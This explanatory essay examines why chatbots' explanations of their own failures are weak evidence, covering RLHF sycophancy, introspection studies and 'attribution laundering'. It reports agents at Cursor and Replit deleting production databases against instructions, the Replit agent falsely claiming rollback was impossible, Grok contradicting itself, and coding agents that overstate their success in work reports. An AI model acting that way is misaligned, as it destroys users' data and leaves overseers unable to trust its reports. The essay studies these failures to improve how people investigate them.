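# Contamination risks when AI systems help write analyses of their own failures

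## When a chatbot helps write the account of its own failure

People often use chatbots to help them write about chatbot failures, in bug reports, social media complaints, essays, research papers and AI developers' safety documents. Sometimes the chatbot that helps is the system that failed. An assistant, meaning a chatbot or agent that runs on a large language model, can search records, suggest causes, propose names for what went wrong and turn notes into finished prose. Much of this is useful. But training also gives an assistant certain tendencies, such as a readiness to agree with the user, and these can determine what the analysis concludes, an influence called contamination.

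### Three situations

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done this. Its answer, quoted in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *wipe your own code now with agentic ai*, began, "I violated every principle I was given: I guessed instead of verifying." Crane wrote about the episode on X, and the agent's confession became a headline, as another had in 2025 after an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's database.

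An independent writer may spend weeks in conversation with a chatbot, working out a theory of how chatbots behave. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026), an essay on the faults of systems like Claude, names Claude as co-author. These writers often have only the conversations to work from, with no single event to explain and no log to consult.

Developers have far better access, and they use their models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's capabilities, tests and known faults, discloses that staff used the model to debug the software evaluating it and to analyze the results.

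### Why assistants lean toward agreement

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build an answer. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous quantity of existing text (pretraining), then train it on sample conversations that show how an assistant should respond (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training usually follows. People choose the answer they prefer from two responses to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

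Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the most widely used version, the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, z)])

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training then pushes the model toward high scores while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is its old probability times e^[β·r(x, y)], rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes.

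These formulas account for truth only through the raters' choices. Raters who cannot check an answer, or who enjoy hearing that they were right, will tend to pick the agreeable one, and the scores will reflect that preference. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model now agrees 64% of the time. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

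Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a false claim grows exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average of e^(β·r) than the other answers. Under gentle training, this depends on which group of answers has the higher average score. Score gaps of this kind were common in their experiments. A model that almost never agreed with the claim before training will barely shift.

Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in working assistants comes from this mechanism. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before it began. But the models were small, and much of their fine-tuning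 data came from larger models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced them indirectly.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sycophancy. Models that had only been pretrained already moved toward a claim in the prompt, and moved further when it came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of being wrong. The second kind, dropping an answer because the user objects, was largely absent in these models but appeared in every model that had gone through later training. The fully or partly trained assistants adopted a user's wrong suggestion on 12 to 52% of the questions they otherwise got right when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came in reply to a correct answer. The tests used multiple-choice questions and two-turn exchanges,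 mostly with small models, so the percentages will not carry over to a long session with a current product.

Still, anyone who investigates a failure by talking to the assistant will routinely put their suspicions into the question and object when the first answer does not satisfy them.

### The deleted folder

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a coding assistant to clear a project's temporary files. The assistant runs a deletion command with the wrong path and deletes a folder of the user's notes. The command is in the session log, but the user, upset, does not open the log and instead asks the assistant why it deleted the notes. The assistant apologizes and offers several possible reasons, including that a run of failed tests had led it to act hastily. The user replies that it sounds as though the assistant panicked. The assistant agrees, and a few messages later both treat "it panicked"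 as the cause. The user then asks for a public post, and the assistant drafts one about AI agents that panic under pressure.

### What counts as contamination

An analysis is contaminated when its conclusion depends on the assistant's involvement in a way that does not reflect the facts of the failure. One test is whether the same evidence would have led to a different conclusion if another assistant, or none, had helped. A friend who read the log of the deleted-folder session without talking to the assistant would conclude that the path was wrong. The explanation "it panicked" came from the conversation, and nothing else supports it.

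The question needs both halves because two assistants with similar training may both settle on panic as the explanation. Swapping one for the other would then reveal nothing, and only a comparison with an unaided reader would help.

A product can help explain its own failure if others can check the explanation. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude then found the cause in the log, a deletion command ending in "~/", which is shorthand for the user's entire home directory. Anyone with the log can confirm this, so it hardly matters that Claude found it first.

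Other cases are harder to judge. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), benvanik, an engineer who ran many Claude Code sessions at once, published a report that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced from its own session logs. The report argued that the model's work had deteriorated because it was doing less "thinking", the working text that a model writes before it answers. It also matched the decline to the rollout of a setting that hid this text. A GitHub complaint made much the same argument, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked it to that executive. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting changed only the display, and that Claude, reading logs with the text missing, "may not realize that the thinking is still there".

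That would be contamination if it were the whole story, but some of the numbers don't fit. The report estimated the length of the hidden text from a signature attached to each block, and its estimates showed that thinking had already shrunk by about two thirds in late February, before any hiding began. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later confirmed that quality had dropped. The company had lowered the default level of effort on March 4, and from March 26 a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A third change, an instruction to be brief, came on April 16, after the period covered by the report's data. So the complaint was right about the decline, partly right about the cause, and misleading about the hidden text. It is uncertain whether Claude's involvement produced the misleading part, because an engineer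 working alone might have connected the same two dates.

The same investigation shows why the definition includes the words about tracking the facts. Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty code changes to review, along with the surrounding code they needed. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The verdict depended on which model did the review, but Opus 4.7's verdict reflected what was in the code. If a team had relied on Opus 4.6's all-clear, its conclusion would have depended more on the choice of reviewer than on the bug.

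Several other problems can look like contamination, most commonly ordinary error. Tuor's reference list credits the paper by Shapira and colleagues to a different author. An assistant may well have supplied the wrong name, but the essay's argument would be the same with the right one. A conflict of interest depends on who stands to gain. Cherny's reply and Anthropic's update both came from the company that sells the product, which would be true even if nobody there had used a chatbot, but the user with the deleted folder gains nothing from panic over a wrong path. Deliberate distortion requires someone who knows the account is wrong, while contamination can happen to an author who is trying hard to get it right.

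AI researchers also use "contamination" in an unrelated sense, for test questions and answers that leak into a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. Such a leak inflates the score no matter who writes up the results. Anthropic worries that this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition.

### Where the assistant enters

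An assistant can take part in any of the five stages of an analysis: gathering evidence, explaining, naming and framing, drafting, and reviewing.

Contamination can enter while evidence is being gathered, before anyone has proposed a cause. The report benvanik published draws on 6,852 session files, and someone had to decide what to count in them. One measure is how often the model used the word "simplest", which the report treats as a sign of low effort. Counting other words could have produced a different curve. In the deleted-folder case, the assistant's account of the session leaves out the command, and the user doesn't notice the omission because they haven't seen the log.

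Explaining a failure means choosing among the causes that the evidence allows, and the wording of a question can influence that choice. Yao and colleagues found that mentioning one of the options without endorsing it influenced their models at least half as much as a professor's statement that the option was correct. Asking a chatbot "Did you panic?" mentions panic as a possible cause, so it could influence the chatbot's explanation in the same way.

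The name then shapes what people think should happen next. "It panicked" suggests gentler instructions or a calmer model, while "it ran a command with the wrong path" suggests a check on paths. People also use words like "panicked" without a chatbot's help. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of a handful of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. The model had tried to change $HOME, the setting that stores the location of a user's home folder, and deleted the folder instead. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". The phrase did little harm there because the explanation also included the mechanism, so readers could ignore the phrase and still understand what had happened.

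When an assistant helps draft a report, it supplies tone and emphasis as well as sentences. The Claude Code report closes with a note in Claude's own voice, which ends with the plea "Please give me back my ability to think." The plea adds no data to the report's tables, but it leaves readers with the impression that Claude has been harmed.

Review is the last chance to catch any of this, and much depends on what the author asks the assistant to check. Yang and colleagues had Claude check that the equations in their paper matched their code, which can be verified outside the conversation. Yao and colleagues discussed their work with models to look for gaps in their logic. They disclosed this and state that the hypotheses and conclusions are their own. The user with the deleted folder asks the same assistant, in the same session, whether the post is fair. The model still computes its reply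 from the whole exchange, including its earlier agreement that it had panicked. It answers that the post is fair and offers to make the opening more vivid.

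## Why a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence

A language model can write a convincing explanation of its own mistake without drawing on whatever caused the mistake. This is called a confabulated explanation. It may happen to be right, but it is weak evidence because the model could have written much the same thing if the cause had been different. It can still seem like a first-hand account because it is written in the first person, often with an apology.

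### Replit and Grok

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," and, at Lemkin's request, rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale.

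The agent also wrote that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not help because every version of the database was gone. This was false. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin posted on July 19, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack quoted a description of the feature that lists "any database changes" among what it covers. The agent had misdescribed the product it was part of, and a user who believed it might have given up on the data.

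Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so that part of the agent's confession has outside support. In these accounts, the only evidence that the agent panicked is its own statement. Masad's main remedy was to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which should prevent such a deletion whatever the cause. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

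A month later X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) described the conflicting explanations Grok then gave users. In some replies, Grok blamed its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quoted one reply in which Grok blamed X's rule against hateful conduct, and another in which it claimed that it "was never suspended" and that the screenshot was fake. BOOM found a reply in French about statistics on homicide and race, and one in Portuguese that suggested bugs or mass reports as the cause.

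RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reported that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". X gave no official explanation, and Musk had reasons to play the matter down, so the true cause is still unknown. But Grok's claims that X suspended it over Gaza and that X never suspended it cannot both be true. A user who asked only once would have received one coherent explanation and no sign of the others.

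### What the model has to go on

A chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence for three reasons. The model often has no record of what caused its behavior. It produces the kind of explanation the question suggests, even when it has nothing to base one on. And it tends to change its explanation when the user challenges it.

A model's explanation is evidence for a cause only to the extent that the model is more likely to give it when that cause is real than when it isn't. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that empty query results triggered the Replit deletion at 50%, and the agent would blame empty results 80% of the time if they were the trigger and 60% of the time if they weren't. If the agent does blame them, the probability rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. These figures are invented, but each premise is a reason to expect the two rates to be close.

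When a user asks "Why did you do that?", the model answers mainly from the text in its context, which includes the earlier messages and any commands and results the software has kept. The cause may be outside that text, such as a permission setting, a fault in the surrounding software or something the model learned in training. When X suspended Grok, for example, nothing inside the model could have recorded the reason.

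Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, started ChatGPT conversations with no history and asked it to explain and apologize for advice it had never given. One complaint was about a startup that had hired a giraffe as chief executive on ChatGPT's recommendation. ChatGPT apologized for having relied "too heavily on superficial traits". An absurd prompt can lead a chatbot to play along, so Shane also tried a believable one, about advice to plant radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT explained that it had given generic timing better suited to frost-sensitive crops such as tomatoes, and promised to tailor its advice in future.

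ChatGPT never gave the radish advice, so its explanation cannot have come from the reasoning behind that advice. It built a specific and sensible account from the complaint alone. Shane concludes that all self-reflection from chatbots is meaningless, but these examples don't support so broad a claim. An agent that can still see its commands and error messages can sometimes find the fault by reading them, as Claude did with the command that wiped a user's Mac. Shane also reports single conversations, which cannot show how often chatbots invent explanations like this or whether newer models do it less.

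The apology itself adds no evidence. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots lack the linguistic and moral agency that a serious apology requires. Even if that view is wrong, the radish example shows that a chatbot can apologize when it has done nothing wrong.

### General knowledge in the first person

If a chatbot's explanation doesn't include the actual cause of its mistake, part of the content comes from the question, as in the experiments where merely mentioning an option moved a model toward it. Much of the rest may come from general knowledge about how AI systems behave.

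Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether a model's description of its behavior is specific to that model. They ran nine sets of behavioral tests on twelve models, counting some both with and without a reasoning mode. In each set, they measured how a model's behavior varied with the circumstances, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer under pushback in different academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict those rates and scored its predictions by correlation, where 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behavior and 0 means no relation.

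The models scored 0.04 at predicting their own behavior when given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behavior about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. An outside model that read a record of the tested model's past behavior scored 0.28, while the tested model scored 0.19 with the same record.

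These were forecasts, and a model explaining a past action may have more information to draw on. Still, the result suggests why a confabulated explanation can sound apt. Coding agents often act hastily after several failures, so a model can write "I acted hastily after several failures" without any information about this particular failure.

### Pressure

People who have just lost data rarely ask neutral questions. Sean Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, reads Lemkin's posts as showing a user who kept pressing the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making everything up. Lemkin also had it write an apology letter to Replit's support staff. Goedecke thinks this makes further mistakes more likely, because a model continues the conversation it is given, and another mistake is a more natural continuation of a transcript full of admitted ones. He advises users to correct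 the error plainly and move on or, better, to go back and edit the message that came before it.

Goedecke gives no measurements for the claim that confessions lead to more mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same pattern from common experience. A chatbot replies "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then often makes another error. The evidence that pressure changes answers is stronger. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, trained assistants usually gave up a correct answer when the user objected and suggested a wrong one. A user who objects to every explanation except "I ignored your instructions" may therefore get that explanation whether or not it is true.

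### Errors toward excuse and toward guilt

The evidence does not show that chatbots always make excuses, so a reader cannot correct a chatbot's explanation simply by assuming that things were worse than it admitted.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports were biased in the models' favor. For behaviors where a high rate is harmful, the models estimated their own rates to be 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of a generic AI agent. In one test of misbehavior under pressure, the self-reported rates were 0.42 below the measured rates.

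Coding agents also tend to present their finished work too favorably. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or lacked support in them. They also studied 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them, and 69% of these had overstated the agent's success.

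When accused of a mistake, a chatbot can also overstate what it did wrong. The Replit agent's statement that it had destroyed every version of the database exaggerated the damage. In Shane's test, ChatGPT accepted blame for advice it had never given. These examples do not show how common false confessions are, but they show that not every confession is an understatement.

### Whether a model can report what influenced it

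A careful user might ask the assistant whether its explanation came from the evidence or from the user's own suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (October 2026) tested something close to this. They gave eleven frontier models factual questions together with a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

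To find out what the answer depended on, the researchers removed the hint and asked the same question four more times. They counted the hint as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted the hint as not influential if the model did not give the suggested answer with the hint, or gave it at least three times without the hint. They excluded the remaining cases. This test requires no access to the model's internals and does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

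Over 1,708 questions, nine of the eleven models credited an influential hint in only 1 to 31% of cases.

| Model | Credited the hint when it was influential | Credited the hint when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% |
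| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini ranks first in the table mostly because it credited hints freely. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model credits a hint that mattered and how often it correctly omits one that did not. Guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scores (0.71 + 0.35) / 2, or 0.53, and GPT-5.5, the best of the eleven models, scores 0.66.

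The hints rarely changed these models' answers. Wrong hints changed the answers to at most about 6% of the trivia questions and 12% of the questions about common misconceptions. But when a hint did change an answer, the user usually could not learn this from the model. The questions had short factual answers. An explanation of a failure is longer and vaguer, so the rates may differ there, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better.

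The researchers then used a method called CREDIT to train four smaller open models to report correctly whether supplied information had influenced their answers. They let a model answer questions with the information, measured its influence by removing it, and rewrote only the final line of each response to match the measurement. They then trained the model on the corrected responses. Balanced accuracy across the four models rose from a range of 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-8B, credited none of the influential hints in the main test, and after training it missed 14%.

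Training improved attribution, but Qwen3-8B still erred on about one response in six across several kinds of supplied information. When two sources pointed to different answers and another AI's answer was the one that mattered, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8 or 9% of cases. Training on user hints alone made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting the influence of search results. When the researchers instead trained it to acknowledge a hint in its thinking, the acknowledgment did not carry over to the final answer, which stayed at chance. Zhou and colleagues describe the skill as accurate attribution and do not claim that the models introspect. They recommend that people in high-stakes settings still check by running the model again without the information.

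### Evidence for introspection

Other experiments challenge the premise that a model has no record of what caused its output. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which later steps can use. A model asked about something it did earlier in the same session might therefore be able to use more than the text itself.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept planted in their activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model had to report whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.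 In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

In another experiment, closer to the question of why a model did something, Lindsey forced Claude's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the activations before the forced reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended. Planting it afterwards had no such effect. So Claude's answer depended partly on its own earlier internal state, which is evidence that it had access to something beyond the text. But Claude also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, and a reader could not have told which part of the answer reflected its internal state and which part was invented.

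Researchers disagree about what results like these mean. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which a prompt pushed a model toward a concept without anyone directly altering its activations. Four open models often mistook this for an injection, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models notice something odd without recognizing that it lies in their internal states. They could not repeat the test on Lindsey's model, which was unavailable outside Anthropic. However, experiments in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where it says the injection occurred, which supports a causal link between the internal change and the report.

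Scores have since risen well above 20% on an easier task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one it was. The open model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its score fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a different layer. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the activations. It was right 99.1% of the time and could beat chance even on a network with random weights. The disturbance therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can report it may still be unable to report how it reached a decision.

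Even when a model has the relevant information, its answer may not include it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found open models whose output probabilities registered an injected concept while their written answers denied it. Training can help. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), researchers taught small models to locate disturbances. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports can teach a model to rely on signals that merely accompany the state it is describing. The models in that study reported more accurately when training deliberately changed the internal state and required the report to change with it.

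*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that a model has only text to draw on. But this evidence is much less useful to someone investigating why an agent deleted a database. Detecting a strong disturbance that a researcher has just planted in a model's internal states is a far narrower task than explaining why an agent chose one command over another, and even the success rate at detection depends heavily on the setup.

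### Training models to confess

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to make admissions more reliable by training for them directly. The model gives its main answer, then writes a separate confession. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the model's reward. This removes one incentive behind the excuses that Blandfort and Pawar measured. The method reportedly produced few false negatives, cases in which the model misbehaved but did not confess. In related work, a model trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

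These results are a good reason to take a trained confession more seriously than an apology given under pressure from an angry user. They mostly show whether a model will admit that it broke a rule. A low rate of missed confessions does not measure how often a model confesses to something it did not do, which is the danger when the user already suspects a particular fault. An accurate confession also does not establish why the model broke the rule.

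### Actions, triggers and motives

A chatbot's account of a failure usually mixes statements that need different kinds of checking. Many concern visible actions, such as whether the agent ran the command, whether the tests passed, or whether the database can be restored. Logs, files and a second attempt can settle these, and the chatbot's word then hardly matters.

In one session that Yang, He and colleagues describe, an agent reported that it had fixed an error about missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. When the user objected, the agent reread its code and found that it discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. This explanation came after the fact, from the system that had made the mistake and under pressure from the user, but it was a good one because anyone could confirm it by reading the code. Yang, He and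 colleagues likewise used admissions to locate disputed claims, then checked the records. For 56 of 395 claims, they concluded that the records could not settle the matter.

Claims about what triggered an action are harder to check. The Replit agent implied in its confession that empty query results had led it to delete the database. A log can show that the empty results came first, but not that they made a difference. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes studies in which a person or a model assigns a cause to each failure from finished logs, without rerunning the session to see whether removing that cause changes the outcome. A proper test would restore the Replit session to the moment before the deletion, then run it many times with the empty query results and many times with normal ones. If the agent deleted the database about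 as often either way, the empty results were not the trigger. Zhou and colleagues used the same logic when they removed the hint. Few users can run such a test, since it requires a copy of the environment and access to the same version of the model.

A claim about motive, such as "I panicked", is even harder to test. A rerun might show that the agent deletes things more often after empty results, but it could not show that panic was the reason. Similarly, Lindsey's experiments could confirm that Claude had detected a planted concept, but not Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense". The PocketOS agent's statement "I guessed instead of verifying" can be checked only in part. The session record can show whether the agent ran a check before it deleted anything, but "guessed" describes its state of mind. An analyst can report the missing check as a finding and quote the rest as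 the agent's words.

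## Attribution laundering: crediting the user with the assistant's ideas

Analysts can't keep an assistant's claims apart from their own findings unless they know who came up with each idea. Attribution laundering obscures this. In *Dead Cognitions*, an April 2026 essay written with Claude, Aaron Tuor defines it as when "the model performs substantive cognitive work and then rhetorically credits the user" with the insight. The assistant typically uses phrases such as "building on your insight" or "As you noted" to present a conclusion the user had not reached.

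The essay's opening paragraph goes further than this definition, saying that the model "subliminally convinces" the user that she contributed more than she did. While editing, Tuor asked Claude whether a passage was conflating attribution laundering with its "presumed (and not universal) effect". The distinction is worth keeping because a user can ignore false credit, or adopt the assistant's idea without any encouragement. The term works best for the false credit alone, which anyone with the full transcript can look for, while showing what the user came to believe requires separate evidence.

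### Two replies to a muddled prompt

Tuor imagines two replies to a user who types something confused. The first is "I think you may be conflating two separate issues. Let me disentangle them." The second begins "You're touching on a really important tension here" and offers to draw out what the user is getting at. Tuor expects raters to prefer the second "almost every time". He also considers that reply false, because the user had no coherent point and the model supplied one.

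The example assumes that the user had nothing coherent in mind, which would be the hardest part to establish in practice. Reply B also presents its reading as a guess, which the user could reject. The replies differ in more than credit, too. Reply A tells the user that they are confused, so a rater might choose B just to avoid the criticism. A fairer test would add a plain reply, such as "There are two issues here, and I'll take them separately." If raters liked B no better than the plain reply, B's compliment and credit would not be the reason they choose it over A.

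### How training might produce it

According to Tuor, raters prefer replies that credit the user, and training makes such replies more common. Users can then no longer notice the misattribution, partly because the raters are also fooled by it.

The closest evidence about raters concerns validation, meaning replies that affirm what the user has claimed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI responses. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from crowdworkers' choices, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Excluding ties, which made up the rest, the more validating response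 won about 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, far less often than "almost every time". Raters might feel more strongly about credit than about validation, but these data don't show whether they do.

Training can still turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Under the formulas that Shapira and colleagues use, a kind of reply that wins 59% of comparisons scores about 0.36 points higher than its rival. Training then multiplies the odds of that kind of reply by e^(0.36·β), which is about 1.4 when β is 1 and about 6 when β is 5.

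The reward model may also exaggerate what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models favored jargon and vague statements more strongly than the judges did. Automated grading is another possible source of pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading rules based on values they had picked as likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, rules that emphasized a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed it. None of these experiments measured whether training makes a model credit users with its own ideas.

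Tuor told Claude that the draft's claims about RLHF were "too strong" and that supervised fine-tuning might contribute too. The published essay still includes the claim that training "ensures the model gets better at this over time".

The claim about users has some indirect support. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in law school admission tests. Access to a language model raised scores by about three points in the first experiment, but people still misjudged how well they had done. This shows poor self-assessment at one moment, and testing whether it gets worse over time would require following the same people for months. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) cites several studies that count against the essay's picture, in which working with a language model reduced people's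 sense that the ideas were theirs.

### The colored text and the prompts

In the essay, Tuor's ideas appear in green, Claude's in blue, and shared or uncertain ones in black. An appendix lists 99 prompts, including some duplicates, that Tuor typed while producing the essay.

In the clearest instance of attribution laundering in the record, Claude found a gap in the literature and then credited Tuor with finding it. Early on, Tuor had asked Claude to find out whether anyone had already taken a similar position. He then asked for a summary of the discussion that marked each party's contributions "(honestly)". Claude got some of the labels wrong. "Also you incorrectly attributed the gap recognition to me," Tuor wrote, pointing out that Claude had done the literature review.

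The same prompt also contains a correction in the other direction. Tuor reminded Claude that the color coding had been his own idea, which suggests that Claude had failed to credit him for it. One error each way is what one would expect from an assistant that tracks contributions poorly without favoring the user.

Tuor later disputed other labels. He thought the whole literature section should be blue and asked why some of it was black. He asked for no color on a passage about fatalistic jokes in the AI industry, because he had introduced the point and he and the assistant had refined it together. Near the end, he objected to a sentence that described his contributions as "high-leverage conceptual moves", because he suspected it was itself attribution laundering. He considered marking such passages in red or italics, then left the phrase unmarked for attentive readers to find.

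The colors are a rough guide to who thought of what. According to the essay's legend, they mark the origin of ideas, but in the second session Tuor told Claude to assign them by who had proposed a block of text, and either party can write a paragraph about the other's idea. Because the appendix omits Claude's replies, a reader also cannot tell who first suggested the essay's central claim, that users come away believing they contributed more than they did. The claim appears in Tuor's second prompt, but Claude may have suggested it in answering his first, which asked it to imagine a piece titled "RLHF teaches LLMs to be Master Manipulators".

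The published record contains a few mistaken labels, which an alert user caught. The essay relies on examples like these and doesn't measure how often false credit occurs or what share of users believe it.

### Flattery, ghostwriting and borrowed ideas

Attribution laundering misstates whose idea something is. It can look like flattery, which exaggerates how good an idea is. "That's a brilliant point" may be excessive praise for something the user did think of. "Your point about the expired token" is laundering if the assistant raised the point, even though the phrase contains no praise.

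Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured flattery by comparing the praise in a response with what the user's contribution and expected ability warranted. Praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. Explaining why a chatbot misbehaved is probably closer to moral reasoning, since there is often no known correct answer. But these rates don't measure misplaced credit, because the test didn't check whose idea was being praised.

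When an assistant credits the user with its own ideas, it gives the user a false account of where they came from, which the user may then repeat in good faith. In ghostwriting, the reader is misled but the named author knows who wrote the text. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports something similar with AI help. In its two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, people did not consider themselves the authors of AI-generated text but refrained from publicly declaring the AI's authorship.

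People also borrow ideas through cryptomnesia, in which they recall an idea they once came across and mistake it for a new one of their own. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about a display for voice conversations with an AI agent, cites earlier research in which people claimed ideas as their own after improving on them. A user could claim a chatbot's idea in this way even if the chatbot had never credited them with it.

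*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scholar who asks ChatGPT to develop a half-formed argument. The resulting paragraph closely follows an obscure paper, Smith (1975), which the scholar has never read and so cannot be remembering. The model does not mention Smith. There may be a record of the source if the model found the paper through a search tool, but there may be none if the idea comes from training, and the resemblance could even be a coincidence. Even if the scholar published every prompt and draft, Smith would still go without credit. Attribution laundering, by contrast, involves only the user and the assistant, so a complete transcript can expose it.

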